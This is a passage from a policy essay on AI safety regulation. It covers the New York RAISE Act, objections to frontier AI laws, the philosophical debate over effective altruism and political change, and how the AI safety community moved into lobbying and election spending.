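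Consumer law cases can change products that millions of people use, but they are a poor defence against catastrophe because most begin after someone has complained or been hurt. Consumer law also does little to control a company's internal experiments that endanger outsiders without deceiving customers.

### How well the objections hold up

Officials know too little about AI partly because of political choices, though opponents of regulation often cite this ignorance as a reason not to regulate. Legislators in New York and California considered compulsory outside evaluation and dropped it. Officials also depend heavily on the companies, and even with access to internal data, METR needed 11 weeks for its study of Anthropic. The government can build expertise when companies give it access, as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation does through agreements to test models from five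 developers before release. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, says voluntary reports have proved insufficient and wants compulsory incident reports, backed by the power to investigate.

Another objection is that legal thresholds become outdated quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That figure mainly concerns using models, while the legal thresholds are based on the computing power used to train them. Training is becoming more efficient too. If Ball's estimate of a 400% annual improvement applied fully to training, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 4 × 10²⁵ next year, below the American threshold, and 8 × 10²⁴ the year after, below even the European one.

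The laws would still cover the newest and most capable models, because their developers keep using more computing power, but would miss cheaper models that reach the same capabilities a year or two later. This gap matters most for misuse, since a criminal may need only last year's capabilities. The original RAISE bill partly addressed it by covering some smaller models trained on a larger model's output. The final act dropped that clause, and its office will not have to recommend updates until 2028. Revenue is also an imperfect test, because a company could raise billions from investors and train a dangerous model before it sells anything.

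Regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them, is a better-supported worry. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed weakening the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. CSIS finds more generally that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Olson's theory predicts this. Lobbying does not prove capture, though. Hochul's stated reason was that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and copying California's definitions also simplified compliance.

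Capture can also mean that large companies use regulation to keep out small ones. The state laws give little reason to fear this, since their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Federal vetting carries more of this risk. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), from the law and economics centre ICLE, warned that a review based on classified benchmarks could favour established companies.

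Developers might also move abroad, but they would escape RAISE and the EU's act only by giving up their customers in New York and the EU, because both laws apply to models offered there, wherever they were built. Limits on release, by contrast, can reduce a company's sales everywhere. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the American restrictions could slow US companies and help their Chinese rivals. No domestic law can entirely prevent that, and a foreign developer with no assets in New York can ignore a fine from the state's attorney general.

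Finally, the government itself may be racing to lead in AI. Conner quotes Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". The RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so a developer's framework doesn't have to address them.

A government can also use safety powers against its opponents. The Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic in court since February to label the company a supply chain risk, which makes it harder to be sure why the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June. Conner accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate but points out that, under secret rules, a president could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other's. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that an administration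 could make approval conditional on changes to what a model is allowed to output.

These dangers are a reason not to give officials unlimited discretion. They are a weaker argument against a licensing statute, because the administration has already restricted and delayed models without one. Conner wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. A developer could then challenge a political decision in public, and officials could still stop a dangerous release.

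## The philosophical dispute over effective altruism and political change

Campaigning for laws takes money, and since 2015 philosophers have argued about whether donors who want to do the most good should spend theirs on politics. Most of them write about world poverty, which was then effective altruism's best-known cause. GiveWell, the movement's main charity evaluator, recommended groups that hand out malaria nets, treat intestinal worms or, like GiveDirectly, give cash to very poor people.

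Amia Srinivasan made an early version of the institutional critique in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), objecting that effective altruists treat "the individual, not the community, class or state" as the proper subject of moral theory. *Can “Effective Altruism” Really Change The World?* (Herzog 2016) added that effective altruists take existing institutions as given and choose among charities as if from a menu. In Herzog's view, people made those institutions and can remake them, but only by acting together.

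Critics make several independent claims against effective altruism. They say that effective altruists treat the symptoms of poverty and ignore its causes, and that their methods cannot measure political change. They also say that effective altruism reduces justice to efficiency, and that private giving lets rich people escape democratic control.

### Symptoms and root causes

*The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (Lechterman, 2020) gives the best support for the claim about root causes. Malaria persists partly because governments fail to control it. Paraguay was free of the disease by 2018, and the World Health Organization credited government policy. Charities that hand out nets do little to build a working health system. They may even delay one by taking pressure off the government and hiring away its staff.

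Political change can also help far more people than charity. Lechterman notes that China's farm reforms are credited with lifting 800 million people out of poverty. But the Chinese government carried out those reforms itself, so they are weak evidence of what a foreign donor could achieve by campaigning.

Freiman (2025) replies in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* that the root cause of a problem is not always the best thing for one person to work on. Suppose hundreds of children are drowning in a lake while the town builds a fence around it. A volunteer can save several children as a lifeguard or join the fence builders, whose success won't depend on one more helper. The volunteer should obviously be a lifeguard. Freiman thinks most political activism is like joining the fence builders, because one more person rarely changes the result.

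This argument works only if the extra fence builder makes no difference. If a volunteer has a 1% chance of being the person whose help gets the fence finished, and the fence would save 500 children, then joining saves five children on average, which may be more than a lifeguard could save. Freiman accepts that politics is sometimes the best use of a person's effort. The disagreement is about how often this is true, which the lake example can't settle.

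Berkey (2017) had already posed a dilemma for the critics in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*. If a person's support for a reform has a good enough chance of making a difference, then by EA's principles that person should give it. If the chance is close to zero, the critics are asking people to make a gesture instead of helping someone they could have helped. Robert Wiblin, of the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had given a similar reply in a 2015 essay, *Effective Altruists Love Systemic Change*.

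Effective altruists already fund work on existential risk, which probably won't make a difference but would matter enormously if it did. Berkey infers that they should also be open to unlikely political reforms with large potential benefits, and asks critics on what principle they favour such reforms while dismissing work on existential risk.

Reform also takes time, so it may help different people from those who are poor today. Lechterman sees this as a reason to favor politics. Effective altruists generally value future lives as much as present ones, and good institutions tend to last, so a reform could keep billions of people from being born into poverty. Berkey points out that many of today's poor would get nothing from it. Donors may be justified in helping future people instead, but they can't claim to do so out of respect for the people they leave without help.

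Berkey's dilemma is a good defence of EA's central principle but a weaker defence of effective altruists, who could accept political change in theory and still neglect it in practice. Whether they have neglected it is a separate question.

### A hundred donors

Berkey and Freiman both ask what one person should do, given what everyone else is likely to do. Freiman quotes the philosopher Brian Leiter, who objects to this way of counting only the marginal contribution, meaning the difference one more person makes. Leiter thinks it "guarantees that the existing socio-economic system will remain untouched".

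Suppose a hundred donors have $1,000 each. Each gift to a charity does one unit of good. A political campaign does 500 units of good if all hundred donors give to it, and none otherwise. The total good depends on what one donor does and what the other 99 do:

| What the other 99 donors do | The donor gives to the charity | The donor gives to the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| All give to the charity | 100 | 99 |
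| 50 give to the charity, 49 to the campaign | 51 | 50 |
| All give to the campaign | 1 | 500 |

If the others all give to the charity, each of the hundred donors does the most good by giving to it too, because a lone gift to the campaign achieves nothing. They then do 100 units of good in total, although they could have done 500 by funding the campaign together. This is an assurance game, even though none of the donors is selfish and they all want the same thing.

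Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, describes a similar choice by two donors between GiveDirectly and a campaign to remove restrictions on immigration. Dietz concludes that effective altruism is incomplete rather than mistaken. Each person should do the most good they can, but effective altruists as a group also ought to do the most good they can together. These duties never conflict, because when a group achieves its best possible result, no member could have done better by acting differently. In the example, a donor who joins 99 others in funding the campaign satisfies both duties.

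A group can act only through its members, so Dietz has to explain how a group's duty would change what its members do. Dietz proposes "team reasoning", in which people work out the best plan for the group and then do their part in it. They can hold back if they expect the others to do the same.

That exception is important. A donor should choose the campaign if the chance that all 99 others will choose it is above 1 in 500. If the others decide independently, even that small chance requires each of them to be about 94% likely to join. Freiman objects that advising people to reason as a team gives nobody reason to be that confident about the others.

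Freiman would use a contract instead. Each donor pledges $1,000, and the organiser collects the money only if all hundred pledge. If they don't, the donors keep their money, receive a small bonus and can still give to the charity. Pledging is therefore at least as good as refusing, whatever the others do, so the donors need neither team reasoning nor trust. However, the contract ensures only that the campaign gets its money, which may not be enough for it to win, and somebody has to know in advance how much to raise.

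Broi (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, argues more broadly that real donors can talk to each other, and that this is one way an individual can do more good. In the example, moving everyone from the charity to the campaign would add 400 units. Even if organising the donors meant giving up the good done by one gift, it would be worth trying with any chance of success above 1 in 400.

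So the fault lies mainly in deciding on each gift separately, treating everyone else's choices as fixed, and not in the principle that each person should do the most good they can. *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, a 2021 article in *Radical Philosophy*, supports this diagnosis, although it is hostile to EA. It notes that consequentialists, who judge things by their results, can assess sets of actions and dispositions as well as single acts, but that effective altruists have tended to assess particular actions.

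Dietz's argument still holds in one kind of case. If none of the hundred donors could contact the others, each did everything the individual principle requires, yet something went wrong. Explaining what went wrong takes a standard for the whole group. But such cases must be rare in a movement that holds conferences and runs a busy online forum.

### Low-hanging fruit

The example is also unusual because everybody knows exactly how much money the campaign needs. Dietz considers whether members of Giving What We Can, an EA group whose members had donated about $25 million, might have done more good by spending that money against Donald Trump in 2016. Hillary Clinton lost despite outspending Trump by about $370 million, and Dietz admits that another $25 million might not have changed the result. Broi points out that donors in such a race can only estimate how much a gift raises the chance of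 winning.

This kind of uncertainty can remove the trap. Suppose the campaign needs somewhere between 1 and 100 gifts, and every number is equally likely. Each gift then raises the chance of success by one percentage point, which is worth five units. A single donor now does more good in expectation by giving to the campaign than to the charity, whatever the other donors do.

But suppose early gifts achieve little and later ones build on them, so that n gifts give the campaign a chance of (n/100)². The first gift is then worth only 0.05 units, and the hundredth is worth almost 10. A donor who considers only the first gift will reject the campaign. Yet the eleventh gift is worth 1.05 units, slightly more than a gift to the charity. Any group of more than 20 donors would do more good by funding the campaign together than by giving to the charity.

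Economists call this pattern increasing marginal returns. Broi argues that effective altruists would probably overlook a cause with such returns. They rank causes by scale, tractability (how easy it is to make progress) and neglectedness (how little others already spend). Neglected causes score well because effective altruists assume diminishing returns, meaning that donors fund the easiest gains first and later money achieves less. Mass vaccination, for example, was an outstanding use of a donation until the Gates Foundation paid for much of it.

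With increasing returns, donors may do better to save or pool their money. Pursuing easy gains can even make the larger goal harder to reach. Broi cites the worry that when a charity offers a service the state should provide, the people most likely to lobby the government start using the charity and stop lobbying.

Nobody knows how common such causes are. Broi finds it hard to name an uncontroversial one, and conceded in *Summary of my academic paper* (2019), a post on the EA Forum, that the objection is not convincing as it stands. One remedy the post suggests is to rank causes by what a large sum would achieve instead of what the next dollar would. Effective altruists could do this without giving up any of their principles, so Broi's criticism is the most useful one to them.

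### What the estimates leave out

Wiblin and Berkey both assume that effective altruists can recognise valuable political opportunities. The usual method is to multiply the benefit of a reform by the amount that a donation raises its chance of success, and donors have since made such estimates even for a single congressional candidate. Suppose a reform is worth 10 million units and a donation raises its chance by 1 in 100,000. The donation is then worth 100 units, a hundred times as much as a gift to the charity in the example. If the true increase is 1 in 10 million, the donation is worth only one unit, and no experiment can distinguish between these two probabilities.

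Lechterman argues that effective altruists favour causes with firmer evidence, ideally from randomised trials. Researchers can test malaria nets by giving them to some villages and not others, but they can't randomly assign people to countries with different health systems. Donors who insist on the best evidence will therefore keep choosing small local projects, even if reform would do more good on average.

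When effective altruists do evaluate campaigns, they may measure the wrong thing. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose ideas helped inspire the movement, praises an Oxfam campaign that persuaded Ghana's government to spend oil money on small farmers. He compared the campaign's cost with the increase in farm spending and estimated a one-year return of 580%.

Lechterman thinks Oxfam won because it had spent decades building its reputation, expertise and local contacts, none of which appears in the estimate. The gain would also be far less impressive if the government reversed it in the next budget. Even a failed campaign might have been worth funding if it had strengthened the idea that a country's oil belongs to its people. Comparing the cost with the whole increase in spending also assumes that the government would not have raised spending anyway.

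Lechterman also cites the political scientist Steven Teles, who thinks that American conservatives came to dominate the public agenda partly because their funders built up organisations for the long term, while liberal funders from the 1970s to the 2000s wanted measurable results. This is one comparison between movements that differed in many other ways, so it's only suggestive, but it shows why a donor might sensibly fund an organisation for years without being able to say what each grant achieved.

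Syme (2019) makes a more radical complaint about evidence in *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*, a forum post about an academic paper. Syme says that effective altruists ignore "systemic evidence", such as economic history and the academic study of social movements. Syme thinks they need this evidence because even the belief that charity does more good than harm depends on a view of how the economy works. Syme takes a socialist view, on which charity may reinforce the norm that what rich people do with their money is nobody else's business.

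One reader replied that this harm would outweigh the benefit only if a $1 million gift for malaria nets did more damage than the loss of about 200 lives. The reader added that human welfare has improved more since the 1950s than in all earlier history. Syme answered that the people who start a movement may contribute more than those who join it later, and that a long period of socialism could save a vast number of lives, but granted that the argument was conjectural.

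Syme is right that nobody can judge a political strategy without some theory of society. But such theories can support opposite conclusions. The economist Lant Pritchett, for example, criticises EA for neglecting systemic change and wants more capitalism rather than less. No one can rerun history to find out which theory is right.

Freiman therefore puts the burden of proof on the radicals. GiveWell expects the $2 billion it has raised to save more than 200,000 lives, or about one for every $10,000, so anyone who would rather have spent that money on fighting capitalism should show that it would have done more good. This is reasonable to ask of critics who think charity isn't worth doing, but less reasonable to ask of every reformer, because a campaign can be a good bet long before anyone can produce a figure like GiveWell's.

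### Justice and democratic control

Better estimates would not show that efficiency is the right standard. Lechterman argues that much of rich people's wealth comes from unjust institutions, so what they call a gift is partly the repayment of a debt. People who repay a debt don't get to decide how the creditor spends the money.

Aid can also put poor people in a donor's power, because the donor can withdraw it at any time. Lechterman cites interviews with 60,000 people in 50 countries, in which people in severe poverty tended to complain more of powerlessness and humiliation than of physical hardship. The interviews suggest that counting healthy years misses something poor people care about, though they don't show that anyone would refuse aid such as malaria nets.

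Freiman leaves such arguments aside because the paper defends EA only as an account of how to help others and accepts that people have other duties too. Berkey thinks it implausible that justice could require someone to support a hopeless campaign when they could relieve suffering instead. But someone can care about justice without believing it requires that. Suppose a reform has a good chance of ending an injustice but would improve people's lives slightly less than malaria nets would. A donor who values justice for its own sake could still choose the reform, unlike one who values only welfare. MacAskill, one of EA's founders, says that the movement is not simply utilitarian. If so, its members have to decide how much weight to give justice, which they can't work out from cost-effectiveness figures.

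Critics who object to the power of private donors often want those donors to fund politics instead, which Lechterman warns may increase their power. For almost two decades, a group of large foundations including Gates and Walton promoted competition and performance-based evaluation in American public schools. Surveys found that ordinary people were much less likely than the wealthy to support market-based reforms, but opponents had far less money to make their case. The imbalance is worse when donors campaign abroad, because the people affected have the least money to object.

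Freiman recommends reforms that are important, neglected and feasible, such as more funding to prevent pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Few voters would notice if the government spent slightly more on preventing the next pandemic, so few would resist. Most people would probably welcome this policy. But a donor who follows Freiman's advice by looking for changes that voters won't notice may also find some that they would have rejected.

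Lechterman proposes several ways to reduce the danger. Donors could run aid programmes as trials, which local authorities would take over if residents approved of them. They could pay for poor people to organise and campaign for themselves. This meets the democratic objection most directly, but local elites sometimes capture such projects, and foreign money can discredit them. Or donors could limit their campaigning to offsetting the influence of other powerful groups, such as tobacco companies in developing countries. Olson's theory gives this last idea some support, since large, scattered groups find it hard to organise even when they have the most to gain. But donors would have to judge who has too much influence, and their opponents may well say that the donors themselves do.

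## How the AI safety community moved from avoiding politics to practising it

People who worried about AI had their own reasons for avoiding politics. One came from the rationalists, a community that gathered around the forum LessWrong to study how to think with fewer biases and included many early AI safety researchers. In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, the community's most influential writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), warned that people treat political arguments as soldiers, supporting every argument on their own side and attacking every argument on the other, whatever its merits.

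The post's practical advice was only that writers who want to teach clear thinking should avoid examples from current politics, and could use Louis XVI instead. Yudkowsky added, "I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical". But the title became a slogan, and many readers took it as a reason to leave politics alone.

Researchers also feared that publicity would start a race. According to Transformer, they hoped to prevent dangerous AI as quietly as possible, so that nobody else would get interested in building it. The fear was reasonable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* brought the danger to a wide audience, but also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI a year later.

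Technical research also seemed more promising than politics. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), the institute originally aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe. For most of the next two decades, it spoke mainly to people who might do technical work.

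### Companies instead of campaigns

Some people who worried about AI chose to build it themselves. Richard Ngo noted in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that safety advocates helped found three of the leading AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, committed $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined the company's board. These founders and donors hoped that careful people at the frontier could influence how the technology developed. Amodei now makes a similar argument for a "Race to the Top".

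Although this looked like a way to avoid politics, critics see it as a political choice because it gave a few people power over a technology that affects everyone. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said in a survey of AI safety experts that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something had gone wrong.

A reader of the LessWrong essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* accused safety-minded people of joining AI companies as "enablers" because they lacked the left's suspicion of commercial motives. The author replied that most employees of these companies are ordinary technologists with little interest in politics. That may be true, but it does not answer Filan, who was talking about founders.

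Nobody knows how AI would have developed without these founders. Google and Meta had their own research groups, so some kind of race was likely. But safety advocates gave the race talent, money and a public justification, and the companies they helped found now lead it.

### Quiet influence and a lost election

When the community did approach government, it mostly went to officials rather than voters. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. It also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in congressional offices and federal agencies as fellows. This approach suited a community that had money but few voters. Congressional offices have little technical expertise, so one well-informed adviser can make a real difference to a bill.

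In 2022 the community made its first expensive attempt to win an election. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy and pandemic preparedness, ran for Congress in a new Oregon district. A super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and EA's most famous donor, spent more than $10 million supporting him in the Democratic primary. Flynn came a distant second with about 18% of the vote. The money became an issue because opponents could present him as an outside billionaire's candidate.

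That November, Holly Elmore, who later founded the US branch of PauseAI, published *Should we be doing politics at all?* (Elmore, 2022). Elmore found the arguments for avoiding politics persuasive but wondered whether they had become "an unquestioned dogma". Elmore argued that effective altruists would probably forgive a charity that had to pay a bribe to deliver aid, but that many would not forgive an ally who talked like a politician to win an important election.

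Elmore also saw a deeper problem with effective altruists' search for actions that achieve a lot with few resources. A policy that most voters already want seldom needs such help, and pushing through one that they don't want may subvert democracy. To protect the movement's judgment, Elmore proposed that the people who set its priorities should not also campaign.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that EA should stay out of party politics. He argued that because most effective altruists lean left, a partisan movement would have few members who could catch its biases, and that idealists under 40 would end up being used by others in political fights they did not understand. He made exceptions for issues on which the parties had not taken sides and for quiet outreach to congressional staff from both parties.

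Eight days after Elmore's post, Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and prosecutors said that more than $100 million of customers' money had gone into political donations. The FTX Future Fund, which had promised grants for AI safety and pandemic prevention, collapsed too, and many recipients never got their money. In December Miller wrote that the donations, mostly to Democrats, should have been "a big red flag", though few people had said so publicly while Bankman-Fried was making them.

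The scandal gave outsiders a reason to distrust anyone who brought EA money into politics. Almost four years later, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Ben Smith in an interview that the EA label has "a lot of baggage" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in the offices of influential senators through Horizon's fellowships. Critics feared that these advisers would shift Congress's attention from present harms to licensing rules that might favour the largest developers.

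Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, wrote in a later forum post that the groups it supports often disagree and sometimes promote nearly opposite policies. This makes a coordinated plot unlikely, but a funder that helps choose which experts Congress hears from can still shape the debate without dictating anyone's position.

### Why the community looks power-seeking

Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when the essay appeared, thinks such suspicion is predictable. He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. The community raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, favours people who share its concerns for jobs and grants, and tries to keep some research secret.

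Outsiders cannot observe motives, and selfish people would do many of the same things, so outsiders look at who would gain power. Ngo thinks this causes several kinds of backlash, including attacks on billionaire philanthropy, "conspiratorial" journalism and a movement to speed up open-source AI.

Ngo admits that every advocacy group seeks money and influence. The claim that the AI safety community does so more than most rests on Ngo's impressions, not on a comparison of budgets or lobbying. But Ngo's warning holds even if the community is only average, because it wants governments to restrict a technology that some of its members sell.

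Ngo recommends work that informs the public or stops anyone from gaining too much power over AI. Ngo also says people should care less about whether officials already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent. Above all, Ngo warns against believing that one's own group must ensure a good outcome, because people who believe this try to control others, provoke resistance, become more worried and then seek still more control.

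Some people with EA motives now keep quiet about them in politics because the label could hurt their work. That is understandable, but if Ngo is right, it is also risky, because a concealed connection makes a much better news story than one disclosed on a website.

### Going public

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 weakened the case for secrecy, since companies were soon racing openly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. It called on all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. Thousands of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Elon Musk. No major developer paused, and in July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI.

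The campaign did more to change how people discussed AI. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum on AI. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

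MIRI changed its strategy for two reasons. It had lost hope in technical work because, by its own account, the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. The public had also taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as its new top priority. MIRI wanted governments to agree to stop frontier development "for a very long time".

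MIRI considered political efforts "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other plan even less likely to work. If governments would not agree to halt AI development, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop it later.

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. Thiergart thought the institute would contribute more through research, especially on safety standards, and expected more from persuading AI companies than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years. Congress has passed no frontier AI law in that time, but California, New York and the European Union have.

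Another risk, according to a reader of the announcement, was that if safety research made progress, or merely seemed to, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. MIRI's supporters replied that it should say what it believes and accept the consequences if it is wrong. The reader's worry is more pressing now that AI agents can fix many measurable faults in small models.

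MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) rejected advice to be more diplomatic. It reported that many people at other organisations privately agreed with MIRI but gave the public a diluted message. Whether bluntness is wise depends on what would prevent a catastrophe. Allies won over by a milder message may never support a worldwide halt, which matters if nothing less would work. But if disclosure rules and safety tests would also lower the risk, it may be a mistake to alienate officials who would accept those measures but not a halt.

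The same document included plans for a short book for general readers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. It argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders. MIRI had said in 2024 that it would not invest in protests, though some of its staff joined them as individuals. In March 2026 Soares spoke at the Stop the AI Race rally.

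Fellowships also changed. Transformer reports that the eight-week Frame Fellowship trains people who make videos for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram to explain AI safety. The community now wanted a mass audience, though Leicht and others still doubted that it should build a mass movement.

### What the main funder pays for

Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion since 2011, according to Smith. Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. The early AI grants mainly paid for training and new research centres. For example, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) cites a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student project that became MATS, which now trains about 100 people at a time for careers in AI safety. Grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million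 in 2025.

In policy, too, the funder has mostly paid for people and ideas. Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that its AI teams spent almost no time advocating particular policies and instead funded others to develop, debate and promote them. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, listed six subjects, including law, company policy and international governance. Public campaigning was not one of them, although the funder would consider exceptional proposals on other subjects.

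The grants listed in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* include $2.32 million for Global Shield, which campaigns on global catastrophic risks. But some advocates think funders still favour research too heavily. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strict rules, closed in 2025 partly because it could not raise enough money.

Open Philanthropy's largest donor, Good Ventures, also sets political limits. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. He said that other donors had millions of dollars available for it and that the main problem was a lack of promising proposals. A critic replied that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, so its reluctance would discourage anyone who wanted to work with conservatives. Muehlhauser disputed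 the figure, and the critic conceded that it could be much lower for AI policy.

Both could be right about the shortage, because people may not propose conservative projects if they expect the biggest donor to refuse. Moskovitz has also personally given large sums to Democrats, which makes it harder for the groups he funds to look neutral.

The funder, Coefficient Giving, has since moved closer to politics. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced in July that Watney, who had co-founded a think tank, would build a team for US AI policy. In May, the funder had published *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026), in which a senior staff member explains the risks to newcomers.

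Berger told Smith that philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical case that neither a majority of voters nor a market will back. That is a good reason to fund research that nobody else wants, but it fits awkwardly with the move into politics. An AI law needs a majority, so a funder that wants such a law has to help build that majority. Berger also said that Coefficient Giving does not spend more on American democracy because other causes are more neglected.

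Other donors have been bolder. Longview, which advises philanthropists, directed more than $50 million in 2025 and says the underfunded areas it supported included American policy advocacy. Late that year, a group of volunteers began advising large donors to back congressional candidates who had sponsored AI safety bills.

Some of the new political money is hard to trace. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises Public First Action, an advocacy group that funds super PACs but doesn't have to name its own donors. Secrecy is particularly damaging to a community that many people already suspect of hidden influence.

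### How to avoid belonging to a party

Muehlhauser considered work with conservatives especially urgent because most people in AI policy lean left. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety advocates should keep their opinions on housing, immigration and the Middle East to themselves. It compares them to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth and then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform, which would lead people to doubt her warning. The essay also argues that staying out of politics altogether would be foolish, since "AI safety is politics" and advocates want governments to regulate computing power and sign treaties.

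The essay's main evidence is climate change, which became a partisan issue in America although everyone has an interest in a habitable planet. The essay blames activists who took up too many other causes, industries that spent heavily to make climate look like a left-wing concern, and remedies that resembled what the left already wanted. Activists could not have prevented the last two by keeping quiet about other subjects. Keeping quiet may not prevent AI from becoming partisan either, because regulation threatens rich companies and appeals more naturally to the left.

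Some readers thought the community should join the left, which already distrusts AI companies. The author replied that many on the left dismiss AI as a scam, while Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis take its dangers seriously. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, which suggests that the parties had not yet divided over AI regulation.

A reviewer of Ngo's essay doubts that this can last. The reviewer thinks almost any issue that becomes salient in America also becomes partisan, so advocates must weigh public attention against the partisan hostility it brings. As an invented example, suppose an obscure safety bill has a 20% chance of reaching a vote and a 60% chance of passing if it does, which gives it a 12% chance overall. If a public campaign doubles the chance of a vote to 40%, the campaign helps only if the chance of passing that vote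 stays above 30%. Some partisan hostility may therefore be worth accepting in return for attention.

Avoiding partisanship can also leave people poorly informed about politics. Some effective altruists now call politics a blind spot, because the community seldom discusses in public what particular politicians are likely to do. The Trump administration's deep cuts to foreign aid in 2025 surprised many of them, although global health had always been one of effective altruism's main causes. Others doubt that the community could have prevented the cuts, but aid groups could have planned for them, and people can study a party's intentions without endorsing it.

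### What remains of the case for avoidance

The fear that publicity would start a race is largely out of date, because companies and governments are already racing. But officials who hear that AI will give its owner decisive power may still decide to build it faster, just as Bostrom's warning helped inspire OpenAI.

Research alone also seems less likely to be enough, now that many employees of the leading companies doubt that their strongest models are safe to release. But Thiergart was right that legislators need researchers, since a law that requires safety tests won't help much if the tests are poor.

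Yudkowsky's warning about political thinking matters more than it did in 2007 because the community now has candidates, donors and allies to defend. A researcher whose salary depends on a politically active donor may hesitate to publish an inconvenient result. Elmore's plan to separate research from campaigning would help, but it is hard to carry out when a few funders pay for both.

AI-focused super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars around the 2026 midterms, which in one respect strengthens Miller's objection that party politics is seldom neglected. But much of that money came from people who want less regulation. McCoy told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result.

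## Lobbying and election spending

Organised groups can influence a legislator mainly by getting a meeting, supplying useful information, mobilising voters in the legislator's district, or threatening to spend money at the next election.

Donors find it easier to get meetings with legislators. In an experiment that the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members who had given money to campaigns. The group told only some offices, chosen at random, that these people were donors. Members of Congress and senior staff in those offices were three to four times as likely to make themselves available.

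Congressional staff cover many subjects at once, so a lobbyist who brings a draft amendment and knows who will oppose it saves them a lot of work. This information is most useful to legislators who already agree, so it does more to help allies act than to convert opponents. Voters are more likely to persuade opponents. A senator may doubt a lobbyist who says the public is worried about AI, but will find two hundred calls from constituents harder to ignore. Threatening to spend money on election advertisements is the cheapest method when it works, because a group that scares legislators into silence never has to pay for them.

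Lobbyists do much of their work before any vote. In New York, the leader of each chamber decides which bills reach the floor, so opponents could have blocked the RAISE Act by persuading either leader. According to Eric Neyman, an AI safety researcher, the state legislator Alex Bores used a great deal of political capital to get his bill a vote.

### The Center for AI Policy

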